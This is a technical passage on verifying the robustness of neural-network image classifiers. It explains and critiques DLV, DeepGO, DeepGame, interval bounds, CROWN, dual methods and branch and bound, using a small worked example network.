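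Searching a deeper layer can also find class changes that a search of a shallower layer misses. In the input layer, the large manipulation from (1, −0.2) to (−1, −1.2) moves the hidden activation from (0.8, 1.2) to (0, 0.2). Two smaller manipulations in the hidden layer have the same effect, the first lowering the first entry by 0.8 and the second lowering the second entry by 1. The activation between them is (0, 1.2), where the margin is −0.7 and the class is B. The input (0.5, −0.7) produces this activation and lies in the box of the original manipulation.

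The order of the steps matters. If the second entry falls first, the intermediate point is (0.8, 0.2), which has a margin of 1.1, so the class doesn't change. This is why the ladders need to include every branch. Two equal diagonal steps to the same end point would also miss the change, because the intermediate point (0.4, 0.7) has a margin of 0.2. Refinement improves the chance of finding a class change but doesn't guarantee it.

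If the manipulations in some layer were minimal, Theorem 2 would prove that the region in that layer is safe, and the condition on regions would then imply that η₀ is safe too. Without minimality, Theorem 3 implies only N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x, which means that the class doesn't change on the chosen grid of inputs. A search at the input layer could have established that directly. So when no layer shows a class change, the deeper searches add evidence of robustness by testing more points, but they don't prove it.

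### The algorithm

The user chooses the layer in which the search starts. The tool then repeats three steps for each layer k:

1. Find a region ηₖ. In every layer after the first, this region must fit the region of the layer before.
2. Find a set of manipulations Δₖ. In every layer after the first, it must be a refinement by layer.
3. Search the ladders for a class change. If there is none, report that the network is safe for ηₖ and Δₖ, and go on to layer k + 1. If there is one, report an adversarial example.

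The procedure ends when it finds a class change, reaches a specified layer or runs out of time.

For the first layer, the user sets the size of the region by supplying the span and the number of spans each entry may move in either direction. In later layers, the tool uses Z3 to check whether every activation in ηₖ₋₁ lies in ψₖ(ηₖ). If any does not, the tool enlarges ηₖ and checks again. This eventually succeeds because a large enough region always exists.

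Choosing the manipulations requires a more complicated formula. For every activation in the earlier region and every manipulation of it, there must exist a sequence of at most h steps in layer k that reproduces the effect. The tool adjusts h and the spans until Z3 finds that the formula holds. Both checks use linear arithmetic over the real numbers with "for all", and the second also uses "there exists". The search for class changes within a layer uses the same arithmetic without "for all", so it is easier to solve.

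To find the class of a point in a hidden layer, the tool works backwards through the layers to an input that produces that point, then runs the network on this input. It uses Z3 for the backward steps through ReLUs and other piecewise linear layers, and it applies the inverse of a sigmoid directly. Several inputs may produce the same hidden activation, because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. The tool can use any of these inputs, since the later layers receive the same numbers and therefore give the same class.

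Because the tool runs the actual network on an actual input, it doesn't report the kind of false counterexample that Pulina and Tacchella encountered. But the input may still lie outside the permitted region. Huang and colleagues note that a class change in a hidden layer disproves safety at the input layer only if at least one input that produces it lies in η₀. In the example, no input in η₀ produces the corner (0.5, 1.5) of the hidden region.

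Liu and colleagues restate the search as looking for a hidden activation that some permitted input produces and that the remaining layers map to a forbidden output. Their reimplementation uses a mixed-integer program to look for the nearest such input and reports a violation only if one exists.

If the search starts in a hidden layer and no input region is specified, the tool only has to find an input that produces the hidden activation and has a different class. Huang and colleagues ran their image experiments this way, starting in the first or second layer after the input. Their parameters limit how far hidden values may move but set no advance limit on how much the image may change. The 2016 blog post raises a related worry, that the changes in some of the supposedly adversarial images might be obvious to a person.

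### The shortcuts

Even one layer of an image network is too large to search in full. The first layer of the MNIST network that Huang and colleagues used has 21,632 neurons, so a grid with three values per neuron would have 3²¹⁶³² points. They made the search feasible with three shortcuts, each of which weakens the guarantee.

**Keeping only the most extreme neurons.** The tool computes the average activation value of the layer and selects the neurons whose values are furthest from it, up to a number set by the user. If p is a neuron with value α(p), the tool ranks neurons by |α(p) − average|. The region then extends only along the selected dimensions:

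from α(p) − s·m to α(p) + s·m for each selected neuron p,

where s is the span and m is the number of spans. In a later layer, each neuron selected in the layer before must feed into at least one selected neuron, and the tool again prefers the most extreme values.

Huang and colleagues reason that extreme values represent more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried choosing neurons by computing derivatives across several layers, but this worked less well in their experiments. With the simple rule, they often found an adversarial example quickly by considering only a dozen of a network's thousands of dimensions.

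That argument supports using the rule to find counterexamples, but it is weak support for using it in proofs, because a "safe" verdict does not cover changes to the neurons the tool left out. In the MNIST network, the tool selected at most 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first layer, or about 0.7%.

**Treating features as independent.** The tool divides the selected neurons into groups called features, which have no neurons in common, and searches each feature separately. It first checks one point from each feature, then looks for class changes within each one. If the features have d₁, …, dₘ dimensions, one problem of size

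2^(d₁ + … + dₘ)

becomes m problems of sizes 2^d₁, …, 2^dₘ. With 150 neurons in groups of five, a problem of size 2¹⁵⁰, about 10⁴⁵, becomes 30 problems of size 32.

Huang and colleagues argue that independence is a reasonable assumption. A picture of a dog has features such as the shapes of its eyes and ears, and they expect features to become more explicit, and so more independent, in deeper layers. The tool identifies features by the same rule it uses to select neurons, their distance from the average, so a group of five neurons may not correspond to an ear.

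Even if the features vary independently, the class can still depend on their combination. Suppose the two hidden neurons of the example network were separate features, each searched while the other stays at its original value. From the hidden activation (1.5, 0.5), either lowering the first entry by 1 or raising the second by 1 reduces the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, so neither search finds a class change. Making both changes gives a margin of −0.5 and class B, and a search over both neurons together finds this corner.

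**Approximate refinement.** Theorem 3 requires the sequence of steps in the deeper layer to end exactly where the original manipulation leads. Huang and colleagues found that enforcing this easily produced very small spans, which made the search unacceptably slow. They therefore accept a sequence if the required endpoint lies in the box between its last two points and those points are no more than a set distance apart. They call this distance the precision and write it as ε, which is unrelated to the radius of the perturbation region. They used a precision of 0.1 for a small demonstration network and 1.0 for the image networks.

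With this change, the argument for Theorem 3 no longer works. The sequence may end across a class boundary from its target. The deeper search would then miss a class change that the original manipulation causes. A smaller precision makes this less likely but requires more steps.

### The two-dimensional example

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network small enough to draw. It classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy is above 99%.

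The search starts at the input layer with the point (3.59, 1.11), a span of 1 and one span in each direction. The region is therefore

η₀ = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11].

The eight manipulations lead to the corners of this square and the midpoints of its sides. The tool checks these eight points and the centre. The network assigns all nine to the same class, so the tool finds that N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x.

But the region contains points of the other class, so N, η₀ ⊨ x is false. Each manipulation covers a whole unit in one or both coordinates, and some of them step over the class change. The manipulations are not minimal, so Theorem 2 does not apply, and the input-layer verdict does not prove local robustness.

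The tool then moves to the first hidden layer and selects neurons 17 and 19 out of 20. To satisfy the condition on regions, it lets the value of neuron 17 vary by up to 3.6 in either direction and that of neuron 19 by up to 3.52. It also chooses manipulations that refine the original eight and maps the resulting points back to the input plane. While both ReLUs are on, each neuron's value is a linear function of the two inputs, so a grid of these values usually corresponds to a slanted grid of inputs. One of the new input points falls in the other class, so the tool reports that N, η₁, Δ₁ ⊨ x is false and returns the point as an adversarial example.

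The two verdicts are consistent. By Theorem 3, safety at a deeper layer implies safety at a shallower one, but here the deeper layer is unsafe, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the input layer is safe.

With only two inputs, a finer grid at the input layer might have worked just as well. Halving the span gives 25 points instead of nine, and a span of 0.1 gives 441. An image has far too many pixels for such a grid. Refining the grid in a few selected hidden neurons is computationally feasible, but if that search had also missed the class change, the tool would have again reported this unsafe region as safe.

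Liu and colleagues changed this part of the method in their reimplementation. They use the search only to look for counterexamples, moving one hidden neuron at a time and taking smaller steps in each successive layer. To prove a property, they compute an interval for each neuron that contains every value it can take, then check whether all the resulting outputs are permitted. If the intervals are too wide to prove the property and the search finds nothing, their program returns "violated" without a counterexample, so it is sound but no longer complete.

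## What the 2017 tool found and how its guarantee was repaired

Huang and colleagues tested DLV on four image classifiers, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. DLV found adversarial examples for every network, often within minutes, and reported some images as safe. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it, but confirming that an image is safe requires an argument about all the points the search skipped. In 2018, members of the same group supplied such an argument by assuming a known limit on how fast a network's output can change.

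### Tests on four image classifiers

In all four tests, a manipulation moved each affected value up or down by 1.0, and the tool grouped the selected neurons into features of five. For the first three networks below, it took the features in a fixed order. For the fourth, it used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many different orders and returns more often to the promising ones.

The MNIST network had 12 layers, 600,810 parameters and an accuracy above 99%. The search started in the first hidden layer and could change at most 150 of that layer's 21,632 values. For most images, it found a different class by changing at most 100 values, and for some it needed fewer than 30. A search took up to several minutes. When Huang and colleagues lowered the limit to 40 values, the tool reached the output layer on some images without finding a class change, and it reported the network safe in every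 layer.

The CIFAR-10 network had 1,250,858 parameters. One picture kept its class as the limit rose from 25 to 125 values, but at 145 the network classified it as a truck. With a limit of 500, finding an adversarial example took from a few seconds to 20 minutes. A person could see the changes in these images but would still recognise the objects.

The largest network was VGG16, which has 138,357,544 parameters and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The search started in the second layer and could vary 20,000 of its 3,211,264 values, or about 0.6%. Changing 6,346 values made the network classify one photograph of a street sign as a "bird house". For another street sign, the tool found no class change within the limit and reported the image safe.

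The last network classified German traffic signs into 43 types. In about 20 minutes, the tool altered a stop sign so that the network classified it as a 30-mile speed limit, with a confidence of 0.79. The tool took only seconds to alter an 80-mile limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30-mile limit, with a confidence of 0.99.

### Comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks on 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's loss. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to find the few pixels that matter most for a chosen wrong class and changes only those, with θ controlling how much it changes a pixel. DLV started in the first hidden layer and took the features in a fixed order.

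| Method and setting | Success rate | Average ℓ2 distance | Average ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 values | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, up to 150 values | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 values | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

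The averages include only the images on which a method succeeded. The distances seem to be averaged over the 784 pixels, in which case the ordinary ℓ2 distance is 28 times the figure in the table. They can't be ordinary norms, because an ℓ1 distance is never smaller than the ℓ2 distance for the same change.

At success rates of 97% or more, JSMA changed the images least, followed by DLV and then FGSM. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image, and JSMA took about ten minutes but covered all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider the two similar in speed. On a single picture of a 7, where DLV searched many paths from the input layer, it turned the 7 into a 3 with a smaller change than JSMA did, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.14 compared with 0.17.

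These figures measure how well DLV finds adversarial examples, not how well it proves that none exist. In the lecture slides *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska (2018) labels the comparison "falsification" and notes that falsification comes with no guarantees. The 2017 paper does not test DLV as a verifier, which would require checking its "safe" verdicts against a method that can determine for certain whether an adversarial example exists.

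Even as an attack, DLV was slow. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, ran six tools on the first 1,000 MNIST test images and counted the pixels each changed. DLV changed 13 pixels on average and took 181 seconds. Their own tool, DeepGame, changed 6 pixels and took 4 seconds. JSMA changed 34, although it had made smaller changes than DLV in the earlier comparison, so the rankings seem to depend heavily on the settings.

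### What a "safe" verdict covers

For the second street sign, the tool left 3,191,264 of the layer's values unchanged. A grid with three positions for each of the other 20,000 values would have about 10⁹⁵⁴² points, and the tool followed one path through it, assuming that the features are independent. It ignored the space between the points without confirming that the manipulations were minimal. The search also started in a hidden layer, so the verdict doesn't give a safe distance around the image.

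The verdict therefore means only that the network's classification did not change at the points the tool tried. Huang and colleagues also interpret it cautiously, saying that changing this image's class appears to require more complex manipulations involving more neurons.

The 500-image comparison shows how much such a search can miss. With a limit of 75 values, DLV found no adversarial example for 47.7% of the images. JSMA fooled the network on at least 92%, so on at least 39.7% of all the images, JSMA succeeded and DLV failed. JSMA's changes were also smaller on average than those DLV made when it succeeded. This doesn't contradict DLV's results, because the two methods search different regions, but it means a failed DLV search is weak evidence that an image is robust.

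Later authors disagree about how to classify the method, partly because they use the same words differently. Huang and colleagues call it complete if the manipulations are minimal, by which they mean that it finds every adversarial example. Liu and colleagues call the same property soundness. Tjeng and colleagues list the method as an incomplete verifier that works by "discretizing the search space". They explain that incomplete verifiers consider a set larger than the network's true set of outputs, and so can't certify every robust input. DLV has the opposite problem because it considers a smaller set, and so can label an image safe when the region around it contains an adversarial example.

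Huang and colleagues justified working with separate points because pixel values are discrete. They considered the benefits of handling continuous inputs, as Reluplex does, "not yet clear". They also doubted that encoding a whole network would scale, since their MNIST network had 630,016 ReLUs and the networks tested with Reluplex had 300.

The argument from discrete pixels doesn't apply to the steps Huang and colleagues used. Their MNIST pixels ranged from 0 to 1, so a step of 1.0 in the input layer goes from black to white, skipping the 254 levels between. In a hidden layer, the values aren't restricted to a fixed set of levels. Even if the tool used steps of one level, letting each MNIST pixel move by up to ten levels in either direction would give 21⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or about 10¹⁰³⁷. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with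 the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

### Bounding the output between grid points

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, replaced minimality with a Lipschitz constant. Suppose that L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin g, so that for any two inputs x and y

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Now place a grid over the perturbation region with neighbouring points τ apart along each coordinate. In the ℓ∞ norm, every point x in the region is within τ/2 of some grid point y. The margin can fall by at most L times that distance, so

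g(x) ≥ g(y) − Lτ/2.

If the margin at every grid point is greater than Lτ/2, it is positive throughout the region, so a finite search of the grid proves robustness for every real-valued input in the region.

In the example network, L = 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. For the input (1, 0.5) and a radius of 0.5, a grid with τ = 0.25 has 25 points, and the lowest margin among them is 0.5. The margin anywhere in the region is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which proves robustness. A nine-point grid with τ = 0.5 would give a lower bound of zero, which is not enough to prove robustness.

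The large manipulation from (1, −0.2) to (−1, −1.2), which jumped over part of class B, would have failed the same test. The two ends are 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. To rule out a class change between them, the margins at both ends would have to exceed 2, but they are only 0.1 and 0.3.

The grid must become finer as the region approaches a class boundary. At radius r, the smallest margin in the example is 1.5 − 2r, and Lτ/2 equals τ, so τ must be less than 1.5 − 2r. A radius of 0.74 requires τ below 0.02, which takes more than 5,600 points even with two inputs. The number of inputs affects the grid size far more. With five grid points per coordinate, two inputs need 25 points, eight need 390,625 and 784 need about 10⁵⁴⁸.

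### DeepGO

Ruan and colleagues built a tool called DeepGO that chooses its points as it goes, concentrating on places where the output might be lowest. With one varying input, it works as follows:

1. Run the network at both ends of the interval.
2. From each of these points, draw a line that falls towards the other at slope L. The true function can't go below either line, so the height at which they cross is a lower bound for the interval.
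3. Run the network at the crossing point. This splits the interval in two, each with its own, higher crossing point.
4. Split the interval with the lowest crossing point in the same way, and repeat.

The lowest crossing point is a lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest output found so far is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other.

For example, when x1 is fixed at 1 and x2 varies from 0 to 1, the margins at the ends are 0.5 and 2.5. If we only know that the Lipschitz constant is at most 4, the lines cross at x2 = 0.25, at a height of −0.5, so the margin could still be negative. The network's actual margin there is 1. Adding this point raises the lower bound to 0.25, so three runs of the network prove that the margin is positive for every x2 from 0 to 1.

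When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests these searches. To evaluate one value of the first input, it must find the minimum over all the others. If every search needed ten runs, two inputs would take 100 runs and eight would take 100 million. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that works on all the nested searches together and concentrates where more work seems most useful. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete and that its difficulty depends on the number of varied inputs instead of the number of neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* identifies the number of varied dimensions as the method's main limitation.

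The speed tests suited this method well, since they used six networks with only two inputs each. They compared DeepGO with Reluplex and with SHERLOCK, a tool that combines mixed-integer programming with local search. On a network with 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds and SHERLOCK almost eight minutes. On a six-layer network with 250 neurons, DeepGO took 15.1 seconds and SHERLOCK almost ten minutes. Reluplex exceeded the time limit on both. Ruan and colleagues took the times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex from another paper, whose experiments ran on a more powerful computer.

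For images, they shrank MNIST digits to 14 × 14 pixels and trained seven networks with 5 to 19 layers. They chose four groups of eight pixels by hand and let the pixels in a group take any value from black to white, while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one picture of a 0, one network's confidence was 99.95%, and changing one of the groups could bring it no lower than 74.36%. No other class could then exceed 25.64%, so the decision was safe against every change to those eight pixels. For a picture of a 9, the same kind of change could reduce another network's confidence to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and group.

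### The estimated constant

These guarantees hold only if L is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. DeepGO can estimate L during the search by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points it has tried and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does not prevent convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the points fill the interval. But the program stops after finitely many points, and it may have missed a steep section.

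The manipulation that jumped over class B shows how this can go wrong. The margins at its ends are 0.1 and 0.3, and the ends are 2 apart, so the observed slope is 0.1. Multiplying by 1.5 gives an estimate of L = 0.15. The lines cross at a height of 0.05, which suggests that the margin is positive all the way along, but it is −0.2 at the halfway point. The upper bound at this stage is 0.1, only 0.05 above the supposed lower bound. That gap equals the tolerance used in the MNIST experiments, so the search could stop there with a false proof.

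A proof needs a constant that is guaranteed to be large enough. One can calculate such a constant from the network's weights, but it may be much larger than necessary. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still estimates the constant from sampled slopes.

### DeepGame and the maximum safe radius

Wu and colleagues try to find the maximum safe radius instead of checking whether a fixed region is safe. This radius is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. In practice, they search only within a chosen distance of the input. In the example network, the maximum safe radius at (1, 0.5) is 0.75.

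Wu and colleagues use a grid in the input space and extend the argument above to other norms. A point can be up to half the diagonal of a grid cell away from its nearest grid point. With n inputs, the diagonal is τ in the ℓ∞ norm, τ√n in ℓ2 and nτ in ℓ1. A margin is the difference between two class scores, so it changes no faster than the sum of their Lipschitz constants, again called L. A grid point passes the test if its margin is at least L times half the diagonal. They conclude that if every grid point passes, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a diagonal farther away than the true nearest one.

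This condition is very demanding. If every grid point in a region passes, the areas they cover overlap, so the whole region must have a single class except at exact ties. So if the grid contains an adversarial example, some grid points near the class boundary will fail. The argument is more useful for a smaller region that does not reach the boundary, where it can prove that a given radius is safe.

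DeepGame approaches the maximum safe radius from above and below by treating the search for adversarial examples as a game. One player chooses a feature of the image, and the other changes one value within it by τ. For this problem, the two cooperate to find an adversarial example as close to the original as possible. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many games, and the distance from the original to any adversarial example it finds is an upper bound on the radius.

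For the lower bound, DeepGame uses A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the point with the lowest estimated total distance. This total is the distance already travelled plus the margin divided by L, since the class can't change within that further distance. In the example, the margin at the starting point is 1.5 and L is 2, so the first estimate is 0.75. This equals the maximum safe radius because the margin falls at its maximum rate all the way to the nearest class boundary. In large networks, the estimate is usually much too low.

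For one MNIST picture of a 4, the search proved a safe ℓ2 radius of 0.012 and found an adversarial example at a distance of 2.84. The lower bound is equivalent to changing one pixel by about 3 of its 255 steps, and the upper bound to turning eight pixels from black to white. The true radius could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200. Rounds of the A* search took minutes at first and could take hours as the tree grew.

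Wu and colleagues prove that the computation required is polynomial in the ratio of the search distance to τ, but exponential in the number of inputs. They estimate that the game tree has about 1000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs. To measure the effect, they divided the same picture of a 4 into ten features and ran the search for a fixed number of rounds each time. The gap between the bounds widened as they raised the number of features the search could change from two to ten.

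The lower bound also depends on a valid Lipschitz constant, which DeepGame takes as given. Wu and colleagues list DeepGO among the ways to estimate one, but an estimate that is too low would make the bound invalid. Kwiatkowska and Zhang specify that the constant must be an over-approximation. They say that computing the exact maximum safe radius is intractable, and they classify the game-based search as incomplete.

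The group later applied the idea to other kinds of change. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) describes DeepTRE, which counts changed pixels and estimates the average safe radius over a whole dataset, and DeepVideo, which alters the apparent motion between video frames.

Finding adversarial examples remained much easier than proving large safe radii. Wu and colleagues tested a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images, with an accuracy above 90%. Changing about five of an image's 37,632 input values was enough, on average, to alter the network's decision. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. The search also made the network classify as green all 500 images that it had not already classified that way, by changing an average of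 3.23 values.

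## Bounding the output and splitting where the bound is loose

DLV and DeepGO run the network on separate points and then have to account for the space between them. Most current verifiers instead pass the whole perturbation region through the network at once. At each layer they keep a simple set that contains every value the layer can produce, and at the last layer this gives a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the decision holds throughout the region. If it isn't, the network may still be robust, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

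### Interval propagation

The simplest such set is a box, with one range of values per neuron. Tjeng and colleagues used boxes to prepare their main search, and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used them to train networks. Describe each range by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

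centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example network, the input (1, 0.5) with a radius of 0.5 gives z1 a centre of 1.5 and z2 a centre of 0.5, both with radius 1. The first ReLU therefore outputs values from 0.5 to 2.5, and the second outputs values from 0 to 1.5. The lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it can't show that the margin stays positive, although the true minimum is 0.5.

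The bound is loose because a box doesn't record that both neurons read the same inputs. It combines 0.5 from the first ReLU with 1.5 from the second, although no input produces both values. This is the same impossible corner that made the hidden region unsafe in the discussion of DLV. In a deep network, every layer adds more impossible combinations, and the ranges widen quickly.

Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of this looseness by subtracting the logits before bounding them. Suppose a neuron's output y lies between 0 and 1 and contributes 2y to one logit and y to another. Separate bounds on the two logits allow a difference as low as −1. If the subtraction comes first, the difference is y, which is never below 0.

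They also found that training can tighten a network's interval bounds. Their training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on worst-case logits, in which the true class gets its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. The radius starts at zero and grows slowly, which keeps training stable. Certified accuracy rose from 80.68%, the best earlier result, to 91.95% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They measured these figures by running a mixed-integer solver on the trained networks for up to ten minutes per image, so not all the proofs came from interval bounds. For networks trained in other ways, interval bounds are often too loose to be useful.

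### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of by constants. Linear layers and decided ReLUs need no approximation. An undecided ReLU does, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is the triangle that Ehlers gave to a linear-programming solver. The triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, do without the solver by using a single lower line. For an input z between l and u, their method, CROWN, uses

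az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where a can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the two lines parallel by setting a = u/(u − l).

To find a lower bound on the margin, CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
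2. Replace each output by one of its two lines, the lower line if its weight is positive and the upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each ReLU's input by the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that produces it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function c·x + d that never exceeds the margin in the region. For an ℓ∞ region of radius ε, the function's minimum is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of c. For ℓ2, the Euclidean length of c replaces that sum, and for ℓ1, the largest absolute value of any entry replaces it.

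The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first bound every hidden neuron, treating each as if it were the output. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³.

In the example at radius 0.5, the first ReLU is always on, and the second has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. Its upper line is 0.75z2 + 0.375. Since the margin subtracts this ReLU, the upper line gives the lower bound:

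g ≥ z1 − (0.75z2 + 0.375) + 0.5 = 0.25x1 + 1.75x2 + 0.125.

At the original input, the right-hand side is 1.25. The coefficients add up to 2, so the right-hand side can fall by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.25, which proves robustness. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because x1 raises z1 and z2 together, so most of its effect cancels.

Here the lower line affects only the upper bound on the margin. CROWN's choice of a = 1 gives a bound of 2.5, which is the true maximum. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives 2.625, and a = 0 gives 3.

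At radius 0.6, the true minimum is 0.3, but the interval bound is −0.9 and the linear bound is −0.05, so neither method proves robustness. At radius ε, the interval bound is 1.5 − 4ε, and the linear bound is 1.75 − 3ε once the second ReLU is undecided. Intervals can therefore prove robustness for radii below 0.375 and linear bounds for radii below about 0.583, while the decision holds for every radius below 0.75.

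Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on larger networks, using 100 images each. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN proved radii 19% to 21% larger, depending on the norm. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the improvement was 26%. CROWN took about twice as long but averaged under 23 seconds per image. The proved radii were still small, averaging 0.00169 in the ℓ∞ norm for the CIFAR-10 network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

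CROWN also works for smooth activation functions. The sigmoid, for instance, curves upwards below zero and downwards above it, so suitable tangents and chords stay on one side of the curve. Bounding such functions took about 20% longer than bounding ReLUs.

### The dual view

Another way to get a bound is to keep the ReLU exact but let the network's equations fail at a price. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, do this with Lagrange multipliers. In the example at radius 0.5, drop the requirement that z2 = x1 − x2 and let z2 take any value from −0.5 to 1.5. Then add a multiplier μ times the mismatch:

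x1 + x2 − ReLU(z2) + 0.5 + μ(z2 − x1 + x2).

When the network runs on a real input, the mismatch is zero and the expression equals the margin. The minimum over all x1, x2 and z2 therefore can't be higher than the true minimum, for any μ. This minimum is also easy to compute, because each variable now appears in its own terms.

With μ = 0, the bound is −0.5, which matches the interval bound. With μ = 0.5 it is 0, and with μ = 0.75 it is 0.25, which matches the CROWN bound. No other value of μ gives a tighter bound.

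A full network has a multiplier for every equation. Dvijotham and colleagues adjust these multipliers step by step to tighten the bound. They can stop at any time because every setting gives a valid bound. The method works for any activation function. For ReLUs, they prove that the best multipliers give the same bound as Ehlers's triangles.

Wong and Kolter had already derived a dual of the triangle problem in 2018. Because they wanted to train networks that would be easy to certify, they rearranged the dual into a calculation that resembles backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in training. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that this rearrangement makes the search for the best multipliers nonconvex, so the search can get stuck at worse ones, while their own version stays convex.

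### A limit on bounding one neuron at a time

By 2019 there were many ways to choose lines and multipliers. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that CROWN, Fast-Lin, the dual methods and several others belong to one family. Each method replaces every activation function separately with a convex set that contains it. For a ReLU, the best such set is the triangle. They proved that the linear program with triangles has the same value as the best dual bound, so no method in the family can give a tighter bound, whatever lines or multipliers it uses.

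The example reaches this limit at radius 0.6. The best bound from the triangle is −0.05, and no choice of slopes or multipliers can make it positive.

To see how much the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed it exactly for ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 CPU-years. The exact limit improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's fast bound. The smallest adversarial change that projected gradient descent found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius they could prove safe. Most of this gap seems to come from the triangles rather than from a weak attack, because the bounds also fell well short of the exact answers from a mixed-integer solver.

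*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit by relaxing a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The triangle uses only the range of z2, whereas this relaxation also uses the ranges of x1 and x2. In the example at radius 0.5, x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is between 0 and 1, so

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 − 0.5x2.

The right-hand side is never negative in this region and never less than x1 − x2, so the inequality holds. It gives g ≥ 1.5x2 + 0.5, so g is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum. At radius 0.6, a similar inequality gives the exact minimum of 0.3 and proves robustness. A neuron with many inputs has enormously many such inequalities, so a practical method must select the useful ones. On standard test networks, the paper's fast algorithm verified more than any method limited to triangles could.

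### Branch and bound

The more common remedy is branch and bound, which picks an undecided ReLU and creates two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. In each case the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, discards any whose bound is positive and splits the rest again.

For the example at radius 0.6, one split on z2 is enough. As before, the margin is 2x2 + 0.5 when z2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 + 0.5 when z2 ≤ 0. Over the square, these are at least 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. Both are positive, so the network is robust.

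| Method | Bound at radius 0.5 | Bound at radius 0.6 | Proves radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.375 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.583 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The bound of 0.8 is lower than it needs to be. Its minimum is at (0.4, −0.1), where z2 is 0.5, so that input doesn't belong to the case z2 ≤ 0 at all. A linear-programming solver could enforce the condition but would be slow over thousands of cases. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) enforces it with another multiplier, β ≥ 0. When z2 ≤ 0, adding βz2 can't increase the margin, so

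g ≥ x1 + x2 + 0.5 + β(x1 − x2).

With β = 0, the bound is still 0.8. With β = 1, x2 cancels and the right-hand side becomes 2x1 + 0.5, which is at least 1.3, the exact minimum for this case. When z2 ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz2 instead.

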